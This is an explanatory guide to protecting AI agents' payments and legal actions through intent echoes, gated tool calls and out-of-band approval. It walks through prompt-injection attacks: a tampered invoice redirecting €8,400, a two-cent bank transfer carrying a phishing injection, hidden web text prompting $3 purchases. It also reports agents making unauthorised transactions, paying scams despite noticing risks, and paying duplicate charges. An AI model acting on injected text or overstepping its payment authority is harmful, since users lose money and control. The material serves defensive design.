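# Confirming an AI agent's payments and legal steps: echoing back its understanding and approving through a separate channel

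## How text an agent reads can redirect a payment

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user by calling tools, which are other systems such as a mailbox, a web browser or a bank's payment service. Agents can now buy goods, pay invoices and send documents in someone's name. As with any delegation, the agent may get the order wrong. A less familiar risk is that a stranger may give the agent a different order. Both risks are more serious for payments and legal steps, because a transfer can be hard to recall and a signature or court filing can bind the user.

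Two checks address these risks. In the first, called the echo, the agent restates what it has understood so that the user can correct it before anything happens. In the second, called out-of-band confirmation, the user approves the exact action, including the payee and the amount, through a channel that the agent can neither read nor write to. How useful each check is depends on how payments go wrong, which in turn depends on how an agent comes to make a payment.

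### From an instruction to a transfer

A language model only produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into action. The program gives the model a written description of each tool. When the model outputs a structured request to use one, known as a tool call, the program passes the request on. A call to a payment tool might have fields for payee, account and amount. The program then adds the tool's reply, such as a reference number or the text of a document, to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next step. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same description of the usual pattern, in which the model converts a request in ordinary language into a plan and tools carry it out.

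Suppose a clerk in a firm's accounts department uses such an agent. A supplier, Harlow Print, has sent a PDF invoice for €8,400, and the clerk types an instruction to pay it to the account ending 4471. Someone tampered with the PDF on its way to the firm and added a line in type too pale for a person to notice. The line gives an account ending 9032 as Harlow Print's new account for payments. The payment then goes wrong in six steps.

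1. The program puts the clerk's instruction into the model's input, next to the operator's standing instructions and the descriptions of two tools, one that opens documents and one that sends payments.
2. The model produces a call to the document tool, since it needs the invoice reference. The tool extracts the text of the PDF. Colour and type size disappear in the extraction, so the pale line comes out looking like every other line.
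3. The program adds the extracted text to the model's input, which now contains two accounts for the same supplier: 4471 from the clerk and 9032 from the invoice.
4. The model produces a payment call with Harlow Print as payee, €8,400 as the amount and the account ending 9032.
5. The payment service checks the firm's credentials and its balance, finds both in order, and sends the money.
6. The model reports to the clerk that it has paid Harlow Print's invoice of €8,400.

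The clerk has no reason to doubt that last message, and may learn of the loss only when Harlow Print sends a reminder. The thief needed no password and no access to the firm's computers. The agent opened the invoice and made one payment of the right size, as the clerk wanted, so a log of the tools it used would look normal. Only one field in the payment was wrong. This makes payments hard to protect even with cautious designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss agents that fix their list of tool calls before they read any outside material, and note that hostile text can then no longer add a call to the list but can still change what goes into the calls already on it.

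### Why a model cannot reliably tell an order from a document

A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to phishing, with the AI being fooled instead of a person. A direct injection arrives in the user's own turn, as when a customer types a trick into a shop's chatbot. An indirect injection is in material the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or the Harlow Print invoice. This material is untrusted content, meaning that it came from neither the user nor the operator (the organisation that runs the agent).

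Among older security faults, the most similar to prompt injection is SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's input, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command instead of a name or a date can get the database to execute it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups both attacks with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, because in each of them a single channel carries commands and data with no firm boundary between the two. Programmers fixed SQL injection by changing the structure of the query. The website now sends the command first, with placeholders, and then sends the visitor's input as values to fill them, so the database no longer parses the input as a command.

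A database language has a grammar, so a parser can distinguish commands from values. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, which receive the operator's rules, the clerk's instruction and the invoice as one run of ordinary text. Developers can label the invoice as data and train the model to respect the label, which makes it less likely to follow instructions in the invoice. But Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data.

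A simple rule such as "ignore orders in documents" would not be enough to stop the Harlow Print line, because the line states where a supplier banks rather than giving an order. If it were true, a careful clerk would want to act on it. The agent also cannot ignore the whole page, because it has to take the invoice reference and perhaps the due date from it. The model would need to judge who wrote the sentence and whether that person has the authority to change a payment, and the text itself does not establish either.

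Trusting only the user's turn doesn't help much either. If a clerk copies the text of the invoice into the chat, the user's turn now contains a stranger's words, including the pale line. Narisetty and colleagues point to this as a weakness of every scheme that labels text by its source, because if the first label is wrong, everything built on it is wrong too.

### Misunderstanding and replacement

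An agent can also make the wrong payment even when no attacker is involved. Harlow Print may have two invoices open, one for €8,400 and one for €4,800, and a clerk who types "pay what we owe Harlow for the brochures" may mean only one of them while the agent pays both. The agent has then misunderstood the clerk, whereas with the tampered invoice it may have understood the clerk correctly before an attacker replaced part of the instruction.

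Under difficult conditions, agents misunderstand tasks often enough for it to show up clearly in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes tests in realistic email, messaging, sales and browsing applications. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and GPT-6 Astra at 6.8%. Because OpenAI built the tasks to provoke mistakes, these rates do not estimate how often agents err in ordinary use. They do show that a capable model can make unauthorised payments even when no hostile text has misled it.

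The echo lets the clerk catch a misunderstanding, because they can read "both Harlow Print invoices, €13,200 in total" and correct it. Out-of-band confirmation lets the clerk catch payment details that injected text has replaced. The clerk sees an account ending 9032 on a display that the injected text could not influence, and refuses the payment.

### A transfer of two cents

A bank payment can carry the hostile text. Blue41, a company that monitors AI agents for unusual behaviour, demonstrated this on the assistant in a leading European bank's app. The testers only had to send two cents to a customer's account and write their text in the description field, where a payer would normally put something like "rent, March". When the customer later asked a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the list, and the language model processed the description along with the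 rest. The assistant then replied with a phishing message that appeared to come from the bank and asked the customer to log in again.

The message would have been hard to doubt because it appeared in the bank's app, in the voice of the bank's assistant, and could refer to the customer's real transactions. No money moved in this controlled demonstration, since the attack targeted the customer and not a payment tool. Blue41 argues that the risk grows with what an assistant can do. If the assistant could also start transfers, an attacker could have used the same two-cent message to try to trigger a payment directly. An attacker who can make the assistant write into the bank's app also makes that part of the app a poor place to ask a customer to approve anything, which matters when choosing a separate channel for approval.

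The bank's filters caught a crude injection with high confidence but missed the testers' version, which on its own looked like ordinary transaction text and became dangerous only when the assistant retrieved it and used it in an answer. Blue41 and the bank discussed several remedies, including withholding unnecessary transaction fields from the model and limiting the links the assistant can output. Blue41 then confirmed that the measures the bank adopted had fixed the vulnerability. Blue41 sells monitoring, so it has an interest in concluding that filters are not enough, but researchers with nothing to sell to banks have reached the same conclusion.

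### What training and filters achieve

Developers defend the model itself mainly by training it to ignore injected text and by scanning its inputs and outputs with filters, which are often language models too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call both approaches heuristic because they make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection.

The strongest evidence for that judgement is a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences. Most had originally been reported to stop almost every attack. Narisetty and colleagues recount that attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and human testers reached 100%. The earlier evaluations had used fixed lists of attacks that were older than the defences. A good score on such a list is some evidence that a defence stops those attacks, but very little evidence that it would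 stop someone who studies it first, as a thief with an €8,400 invoice would.

An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 against strong injections, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates for some rival models were as high as 92%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%. The measured rates rose more slowly, probably because injections succeeded easily in some of the tested situations and hardly ever in others. Some set-ups may therefore be quite safe, but a firm that uses an agent to pay invoices has no simple way to find out whether its own is one of them.

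Models have become much harder to fool since those two results, but the improvement is uneven across settings. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, as an agent does when it clicks through a banking website, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, against 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On the same test, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within fifteen attempts. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, which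 The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats as a possible turning point. It may be one, but zero failures in 129 trials is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and that assumes future attacks resemble the tested ones.

OpenAI's progress comes largely from GPT-Red, a model it trained to write prompt injections and then used to train its products against them. OpenAI says this made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones, which reach the agent through content it reads, such as an invoice. The indirect rate fell to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own GPT-Red evaluations.

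The Astra card also reports a less favourable outside test. Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks, with unauthorised financial transactions among the possible harms, and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% can't be ranked against the 2.0% for Opus 5, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's comparison and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so the two companies evidently did not run the same test under the same conditions. Attackers also keep changing their methods. In November 2026, the security vendor PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, in which attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider.

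These percentages come from strong attacks in test environments. Most invoices contain no attack, so the percentages are not the chance that a particular firm will lose money to a particular invoice. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on a significant scale. But even a small success rate could make fraud profitable. If 0.2% carried over to real invoices, a thief who sent the Harlow Print trick to 10,000 firms with payment agents could expect about twenty transfers, or €168,000, for the price of some emails.

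### The agent's own pause

In a 2025 article, OpenAI called robustness to prompt injection a "hard, open problem", and in December of that year it judged that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Narisetty and colleagues quote the second statement as the industry's concession. ChatGPT's agent stops and asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase, and OpenAI tells users to check carefully that the action is right and that any information to be shared is appropriate. It also advises against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because the latitude they give makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model, even one that should ask before it acts.

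Pausing for approval reduces harm but doesn't eliminate it. In the workplace tests for the Astra card, OpenAI ran each model with and without a written confirmation policy, which lists when the model must stop and get the user's approval. The policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the reason may be that the policy is an instruction to the model, which receives it in the same input as the clerk's request and the text of the invoice. A rule enforced in software outside the model would hold the payment whatever the model produced. A written policy instead depends on the model's ability to tell whose instructions to follow, which is what injection attacks. Even a model that follows the policy exactly can ask the wrong question. If it has accepted 9032 as Harlow Print's new account, it may stop as instructed and ask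 only whether to pay Harlow Print €8,400, and the clerk, who wants to pay Harlow Print, will say yes.

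## Deciding which actions a person must confirm

A firm can use a gate, instead of the model, to decide when to pause. The gate is a service outside the agent that receives every tool call before it takes effect. It runs ordinary code on the call's fields, then lets the call through, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves.

The gate should send a person only the calls where they might notice something that code would miss. Holding every call would be the simplest policy, but each prompt leaves people with less attention for the next, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them (approval fatigue).

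### Do agents take more care when more is at stake?

Agents can't be relied on to decide which actions a person must confirm, because they are only slightly more cautious when the stakes are much higher. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) graded planted requests by what they put at risk and measured how often agents complied. When the request came from someone who was not entitled to make it, agents obeyed in 45.9% of runs where the step was reversible and in 44.8% where it moved money or sent out a password. For injected instructions, the rates were 16.4% and 12.2%.

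Agents are also less careful with payments than with passwords and other sensitive details. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent agents to them on ordinary errands such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, the site deceived the agent in 11% to 35% of cases. Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams aimed at getting a payment, but with only 2% of those aimed at getting credentials, card details or access to a digital wallet. In 220 of the 492 successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk on the site before going ahead. Noticing a risk did not reliably make the agent stop, so something outside the model has to trigger the pause.

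### Sorting a tool call

A good first test is whether an action can be reversed, which depends more on the details of the call than on which tool the agent uses. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of small models that hand hard steps to larger ones, classifies calls as reading, changes that are easy to undo, changes that outsiders can see or that affect money or privacy, and actions that are destructive or hard to reverse. Two calls to the same tool can fall into different tiers. Similarly, a payment tool can send €40 to a courier the firm has used for years or €8,400 to an unknown account.

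*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that monitoring and later repair are not enough when a harm is irreversible and larger than the firm is willing to bear. The firm then needs either a permission the agent cannot hold or a separate route, with its own authorisation, that does not run through an agent. The refused and held groups correspond to these two options, respectively.

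The gate can apply the checks below in order. The amounts are examples for the firm that owes Harlow Print. The intent record is the clerk's instruction, stored as fixed fields before the agent reads any outside content.

1. If the call only reads, or makes a change the user can easily undo, such as saving a draft, allow it.
2. If the agent should never make the call, refuse it. Examples are a payment above €25,000, a payment to a blocked payee, and any change to the gate's own rules.
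3. If the call has legal effect, such as signing, filing or accepting terms, hold it whatever the amount.
4. If the payee is new, or the account differs from the one in the firm's supplier register, hold it. Hold any change to the register as well.
5. If the amount is over €1,000, if it would push a running total past its limit, or if the firm has already paid the same invoice number, hold it.
6. If the agent has read untrusted content since the instruction, compare the payee, account and amount with the intent record, the register and any purchase order. Hold the call if one of them has no match.
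7. Allow a payment that has passed every check and add it to the running total. Refuse any other call.

The tampered invoice fails at check 4 because the register lists 4471 for Harlow Print, but the call has 9032. If the agent had used the right account, check 5 would still have held the €8,400 payment because of its size. The €40 courier payment goes through.

Legal steps need their own check because the sum involved is a poor guide to their importance. An agent that orders €40 of paper may have to click "I accept" on new terms of supply, and those terms could matter far more than the price. The register also needs protection. If the agent could edit the register freely, an attacker could get it to store 9032 as Harlow Print's account, and the changed account would then count as known.

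Check 6 is a softer form of a principle from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who hold that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Narisetty and colleagues connect this with Biba's integrity model from the 1970s, in which a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data and may no longer authorise anything above it. The program can regain its level only through an endorsement from a trusted channel, such as a person's approval. An agent that pays invoices reads one before almost every payment, so under the strict rule a person would have to approve nearly every payment.

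Checking individual fields reduces the load on the user. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for approval displays, raises the risk level if the call contains a recipient or an amount that the user never named, or if the user asked only for information and the agent tries to commit to something. A single tap is enough when every detail comes from the user. Narisetty and colleagues point out that software that monitors only tool calls and replies can't observe how the model got from a line in a document to a value in a call. Comparing an account with the register works without that information, because 9032 is missing from the register wherever the model found it.

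### What rules outside the model achieve

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that checks an agent's tool calls against rules. The rules allow or forbid named tools and can set conditions on a call's fields, such as allowing messages to only one colleague. The gate blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model drafts the rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules with the new ones. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect at once, while any change that would permit something new needs approval.

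Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, messaging, travel and banking tasks and the material they read contains injected instructions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. In 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on part of the benchmark with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and in the banking tasks from 19.0% to 1.9%. An attack they designed against Progent succeeded no more often, at 2.6%, but they tried only one such attack and say it may have been weak.

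With Progent, the share of tasks that the small model completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. All of that loss came from the messaging and office tasks. In banking, the model completed 31.9% of tasks with or without Progent. Fixed rules may suit payments better than office work, since a payment has few fields and a firm usually knows in advance whom it pays.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, turns the user's request into a small program before the agent reads any outside material, and the software that runs the program tracks where each value came from. A rule can then require that the account number in a payment come from the user and not from a PDF. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, contrasts such guarantees with AI-based detection, which works only some of the time. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo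 tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded.

That seven-point loss may not carry over to other set-ups. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on all 629 attack cases in AgentDojo. CaMeL again stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 31.0% of the attacked tasks. Progent let 3.8% of attacks through and completed 53.6%. The adaptation may account for part of CaMeL's loss, but a firm should still expect to measure the loss on its own tasks.

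*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest test on payments alone. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attacks that people wrote for a public contest with prize money and replayed them against 14 models in a simulated bank. Under policies that allowed some recipients and forbade others, money reached a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without a gate and in none of 69,297 runs with one. The gate did not block every payment, since 25,370 runs with the gate included a successful one. The test included no ordinary customers, so it doesn't estimate how often such a gate would stop a legitimate payment. Uchibeke's company developed the specification that the gate follows.

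### What fixed rules cannot judge

Uchibeke acknowledges the limits of that zero. A list of approved recipients restricts where the money may go, but it doesn't establish whether the person asking was entitled to it, whether the stated purpose was real, or whether someone had manipulated the model. If the clerk meant to pay one of the two open Harlow Print invoices and the agent pays both, the payments still pass every check on payee and account.

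A spending limit has the same weakness. In one ScamWorld case, an agent booking a rental sent a $150 deposit to a private owner, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Wu and colleagues found that agents which voiced a concern and then paid usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees or private payees. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Comparing $150 with a limit of $200 doesn't show whether the user would have accepted a deposit that didn't count towards the rent. The user could decide that in seconds if shown the site's sentence about the deposit.

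Some tasks also require the agent to act on what a stranger wrote. "Pay whatever the invoice says" lets the supplier set the amount, and without a purchase order the gate has nothing to compare it with. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the area, and the current answer is to ask the user. They also note that controls on actions don't prevent harm spread through text. If a poisoned document leads the agent to report that a bill is overdue, and the clerk then orders the payment, every detail in the call that reaches the gate came from the clerk.

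### Four hundred payments a month

The number of prompts a trigger produces depends on the firm's payments. Suppose Harlow Print's customer makes 400 payments in a month with 21 working days. Of these, 70 are over €1,000. Twenty go to payees the firm has never paid before, and 6 go to known suppliers whose account has changed. Of those 26 payments, 9 are also over €1,000. A firm can replace these assumed figures with counts from its own ledger.

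| What a person confirms | Prompts a month | Prompts per working day | What goes through without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 400 | 19 | Nothing, as long as the approver reads each prompt |
| Payments over €1,000 | 70 | 3.3 | 17 payments to new or changed accounts, and any fraud that stays small |
| New payees and changed accounts | 26 | 1.2 | Duplicates, wrong amounts and unwanted payments to known suppliers |
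| Over €1,000, or a new or changed account | 87 | 4.1 | Errors of up to €1,000 with known suppliers |

Confirming all 400 payments at two minutes each takes more than 13 hours a month. If one is fraudulent, the approver has to spot it among 399 that are fine, and by then will have a strong habit of approving.

With the €1,000 threshold, the firm catches the tampered Harlow Print invoice only because the invoice exceeds that amount. It would pay a €950 invoice tampered with in the same way.

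Confirming only new payees and changed accounts is the most efficient protection against redirected money. It takes less than an hour a month and catches a false account whatever the amount, if the register is right. But it doesn't catch misunderstandings. If the clerk wanted to pay only the €4,800 invoice and the agent pays both invoices, €13,200 goes to the correct account without a confirmation prompt.

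Combining the amount and payee triggers gives 87 prompts (70 plus 26, minus the 9 payments that meet both triggers), or about three hours of work a month. The other 313 payments are all small and go to accounts the firm already knows. This looks like the best of the four options for most firms, though check 6 will add prompts wherever an invoice has no purchase order.

### Why a threshold needs a running total

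A threshold on single payments limits the size of each loss but not the number of losses. If payments up to T need no confirmation and an attacker can cause n of them, the loss can reach n × T, and the attacker has a large influence on n.

Attackers have already tried to get AI agents to pay small sums. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as software documentation, with text hidden from human visitors that told AI agents to buy a $3 developer licence. Zscaler, a security company, tested an agent with browsing and payment tools on 26 models, in a closed environment without real money. Four of the models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The people behind the site had ten linked code repositories that led to similar sites.

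Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the company suspects the sums, between $1 and $5, were deliberately kept too low to set off fraud alerts or exceed agents' usual spending limits. Zscaler's test did not examine this, because its agent had no spending limit. It is also unclear whether any agent outside the laboratory has paid. The OECD incident database entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), mentions financial losses, but the wallet that Zscaler traced had received only payments larger than the site requested. Still, a $3 request would fall below any confirmation threshold that a firm is likely to choose.

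A running total closes this gap. The gate keeps S, the sum it has let through without a person over the past 30 days, and allows a payment of amount a only if a ≤ T and S + a ≤ C, where C is the cumulative limit. The agent can then never spend more than C in any 30 days without approval. For example, a software team's agent might be allowed to pay up to $5 at a time to unfamiliar sellers, with a cumulative limit of $20. Six fees of $3 go through, totaling $18. The seventh would bring the total to $21, so the gate holds it for approval. With the threshold alone, a thousand such fees would cost $3,000 without prompting anyone.

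Several details decide whether the limit works:

- The gate has to count payments that are still pending, or an agent that sends ten at once will pass ten times against the same total.
- A rolling 30-day period is safer than a calendar month, which allows nearly twice the limit within a few hours around midnight on the last day.
- All of a firm's agents should share one total, and all unfamiliar payees should too, because an attacker can use a new name for every request.

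*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, combines several such checks, though they can allow more than they appear to. Its gate tests the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the balance that would remain and, last, the running limits. An optional check sends a payment for review if the agent has not yet paid successfully under the policy being applied, but it would not catch a new payee after that first payment. AESP also approves a call if any one of several policies accepts it, so adding a policy can only widen what the agent may do.

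Even a good running total will miss a small mistake that stays under the limit. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models a budget for buying financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine. The sums were tiny, sometimes a tenth of a cent, so they would barely have counted toward a cumulative limit. The duplicate test in check 5 addresses this problem, and Chen and colleagues likewise recommend receipt and price checks before an agent pays.

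### When products ask, as of late 2026

Consumer agents mostly decide when to ask for confirmation by the type of action, not the amount. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation" before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment, such as a booking or a payment. Permission to visit a website is a separate setting, so a user who has allowed a shop's site is still asked before a purchase. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* adds deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages to the list, and states that instructions from a website cannot authorise any of these actions. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks in the chat, and its help page doesn't specify whether software outside the model enforces the pause.

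This is stricter than a threshold and suits someone who buys a few things a month, but at 400 payments it would produce the 19 prompts a day in the table. OpenAI's products have also changed quickly. In February 2025 its agent Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs, which AARP describes as the agent going "rogue". OpenAI trained Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, to refuse all bank transfers. OpenAI's page *ChatGPT agent* now lists the product as no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser.

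Anthropic leaves more to the agent by default. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says the browser side panel starts in "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude works continuously, reviews each action for safety and pauses if something needs approval. *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* says Claude asks for confirmation before certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Users who want to be asked before every action can switch to "Manually approve", formerly called "Ask before acting". In the automatic mode, whether a person sees a purchase may therefore depend on an automated risk assessment, and the ScamWorld agents often got that kind of judgement wrong when money was involved.

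Payment tools built for agents often don't ask a person to confirm each purchase. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, agents bought data through x402, a protocol for paying per web request, using a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar. The client set a budget beforehand, and the agent chose the sellers and paid them. Asking a person to approve a charge of a tenth of a cent would make little sense, so the budget, the running total and the check for duplicate payments have to prevent mistakes on their own. They have to do so before the payment, because the client cannot reverse a settled x402 payment by correcting the agent. Other payment systems use a mandate, a signed record of what the user allows, which can also replace confirmation of each purchase.

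## Restating the instruction so the user can correct it

The gate's fixed rules can't determine what the clerk meant. If the clerk types "pay Harlow Print what we owe them", only the clerk knows whether that covers one open invoice or both. The echo shows the clerk how the agent understood the instruction, so they can correct it before the payment is made.

The agent uses the intent record to restate an instruction exactly, because the sentence it received is not definite enough. A person can check the record's fields one at a time, and a program can later compare them with the payment.

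### From a sentence to a record

Suppose the two open invoices in the firm's ledger are €8,400 for brochures, due on Friday, and €4,800 for catalogues, due in three weeks. A program that reads only the clerk's sentence, the ledger and the supplier register could fill in the record like this.

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of request | An order to pay | Stated ("pay") |
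| Payee | Harlow Print | Stated |
| Account | Ending 4471 | Inferred from the supplier register |
| Invoices | Brochures and catalogues | Inferred from "what we owe" and the ledger |
| Amount | €13,200 | Inferred by adding the two invoices |
| Paying account | The firm's main account | Inferred from past payments |
| Date | Today | Inferred, because the clerk gave none |
| Limit | One payment per invoice, today only | Inferred from the firm's standing rules |

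The clerk's seven words specify two of the eight fields, so the agent has to infer the other six. Most of these inferences are safe, but the choice of invoices is not, and the amount depends on it. Read literally, "what we owe them" covers both invoices, but many clerks would use the same words to mean only the one due this week.

The first field is worth recording even if it seems obvious, because agents do get it wrong. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, includes scenarios in which the user asks whether something is feasible, requests a draft or refers to something ambiguously, and the agent treats this as permission to act. For example, "Can we pay Harlow Print this week?" is a question about cash, so a safe agent answers it and waits for an explicit order before paying.

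A language model can extract the fields, and ordinary code can then clean them up. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a prototype, IntentFlow, that works this way. A small model lists the requested action and the expected recipient, file, web address, participants or date. Code then converts dates to a standard form and drops any field that the chosen tool doesn't have. A directory that the researchers wrote by hand maps phrases such as "my manager" to a single address. If the directory has no entry for a phrase, IntentFlow blocks the call or asks the user, unless the request itself contains the value.

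It is also safer for a person to decide in advance which fields matter. When IntentFlow had to identify them for unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of the fields that determine whom or what a call reaches. A payment tool has few such fields, so listing them by hand takes minutes.

Some of a user's requirements don't fit in a structured data field. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* describes a toolkit in which American Express stores a cardholder's intent in structured form before an agent can pay. The article's example is a request for a "quiet hotel room under $250". Software can check the price, but a room on a busy street could also cost less than $250. The record should keep "quiet" as a condition in the user's own words, and the agent should report what it found about noise before it books.

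If software copies incoming invoices into the ledger and nobody checks them, the ledger's figures are also untrusted content, even though they sit in the firm's own system. The same goes for text that the clerk pastes into the chat.

### When to ask instead of guessing

*CHEQ*, a draft protocol for human confirmation (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), gives the example of a traveller who discusses business class and coach with an agent at length, then writes "go ahead and book it". The agent books business class, which the traveller can't afford. The traveller clearly asked for a booking but didn't say which class, and the agent chose without asking.

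An agent should ask the user when the trusted records allow more than one plausible reading and the difference affects a field that matters. If one reading is much more likely than the others and the user would spot a mistake at a glance, the agent can fill in the value and mark it as inferred. In the Harlow Print record, the agent can take the account from the register and default to today's date, but it should ask about the invoices: "Both invoices, or only the brochures that are due on Friday?"

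An agent's clarifying questions have to cover the most critical missing information. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' control, a model loses four of ten points if its questions fail to do this. For example, if both invoices are in euros, asking the clerk which currency to use takes up some of the clerk's patience and gives the agent no new information.

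A model could also try to predict the user's answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. The paper proposes using such predictions to draft a form that the user then edits. The accuracy is good enough for that, but with about one prediction in seven wrong, it would be a poor substitute for asking. The paper also recommends checking the task for ambiguities before execution begins, so that the model can ask its questions together during planning instead of interrupting the work.

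Asking the user about unclear cases can let a strict system approve more legitimate requests. Ameur and colleagues ran IntentFlow on 30 legitimate requests that involved web addresses, many of which it could not match to its list of known services. It let 14 of the 30 through when it blocked every case it could not resolve, and 28 when it asked a user about those cases instead. None of 30 attacks succeeded in either set-up. The user was a simulation that always answered correctly, so 28 is an upper limit on what to expect with real users.

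Some evidence suggests that clarification also helps the agent do the work. In a proof-of-concept experiment, *Prism* (2026) placed a clarification step before an agent called XAgent, which then worked from the clarified record. XAgent performed better and created fewer unnecessary sub-tasks.

### Explicit, implicit and no confirmation

Designers of voice assistants dealt with this problem before agents could make payments, because speech recognition often gets words wrong. Google's developer guide *Confirmations* separates the details of a request, which it calls parameters, from the action itself. An assistant can confirm either in three ways.

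- With explicit confirmation, the assistant asks and waits for an answer: "Do you want to pay €8,400 to Harlow Print?" Google reserves this for actions that are hard to undo, such as completing a transaction, and for details where a misunderstanding would be costly, such as names and addresses.
- With implicit confirmation, the assistant works the details into its reply and carries on: "Here are the two open invoices from Harlow Print." Google recommends this for most requests. The user can object, but the assistant doesn't wait.
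- With no confirmation, the assistant simply acts. This fits commands such as "stop", where the result shows at once that the assistant understood.

Google's order of frequency suits an assistant that mostly looks things up and sets alarms. It also suits much of a payment agent's work, such as searching the ledger or saving a draft. For the payment itself, implicit confirmation fails because it treats silence as agreement. Google's implicit confirmation of actions also comes after the assistant has acted, so a clerk who reads "I've paid Harlow Print €13,200" and spots a mistake can only try to get the money back.

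Google advises developers to let users correct a misunderstanding in one step. If the assistant has misunderstood a time, the user should be able to answer "No, 7 AM" without starting again. For a payment, the agent should then restate the corrected details, because it can misunderstand a correction as easily as the original order.

### Vague and complete echoes

An agent might reply to the clerk, "I'll settle the balance with Harlow Print. Shall I go ahead?" This is an explicit confirmation, but it is as vague as the clerk's instruction, so the clerk will probably say yes whichever invoices they had in mind.

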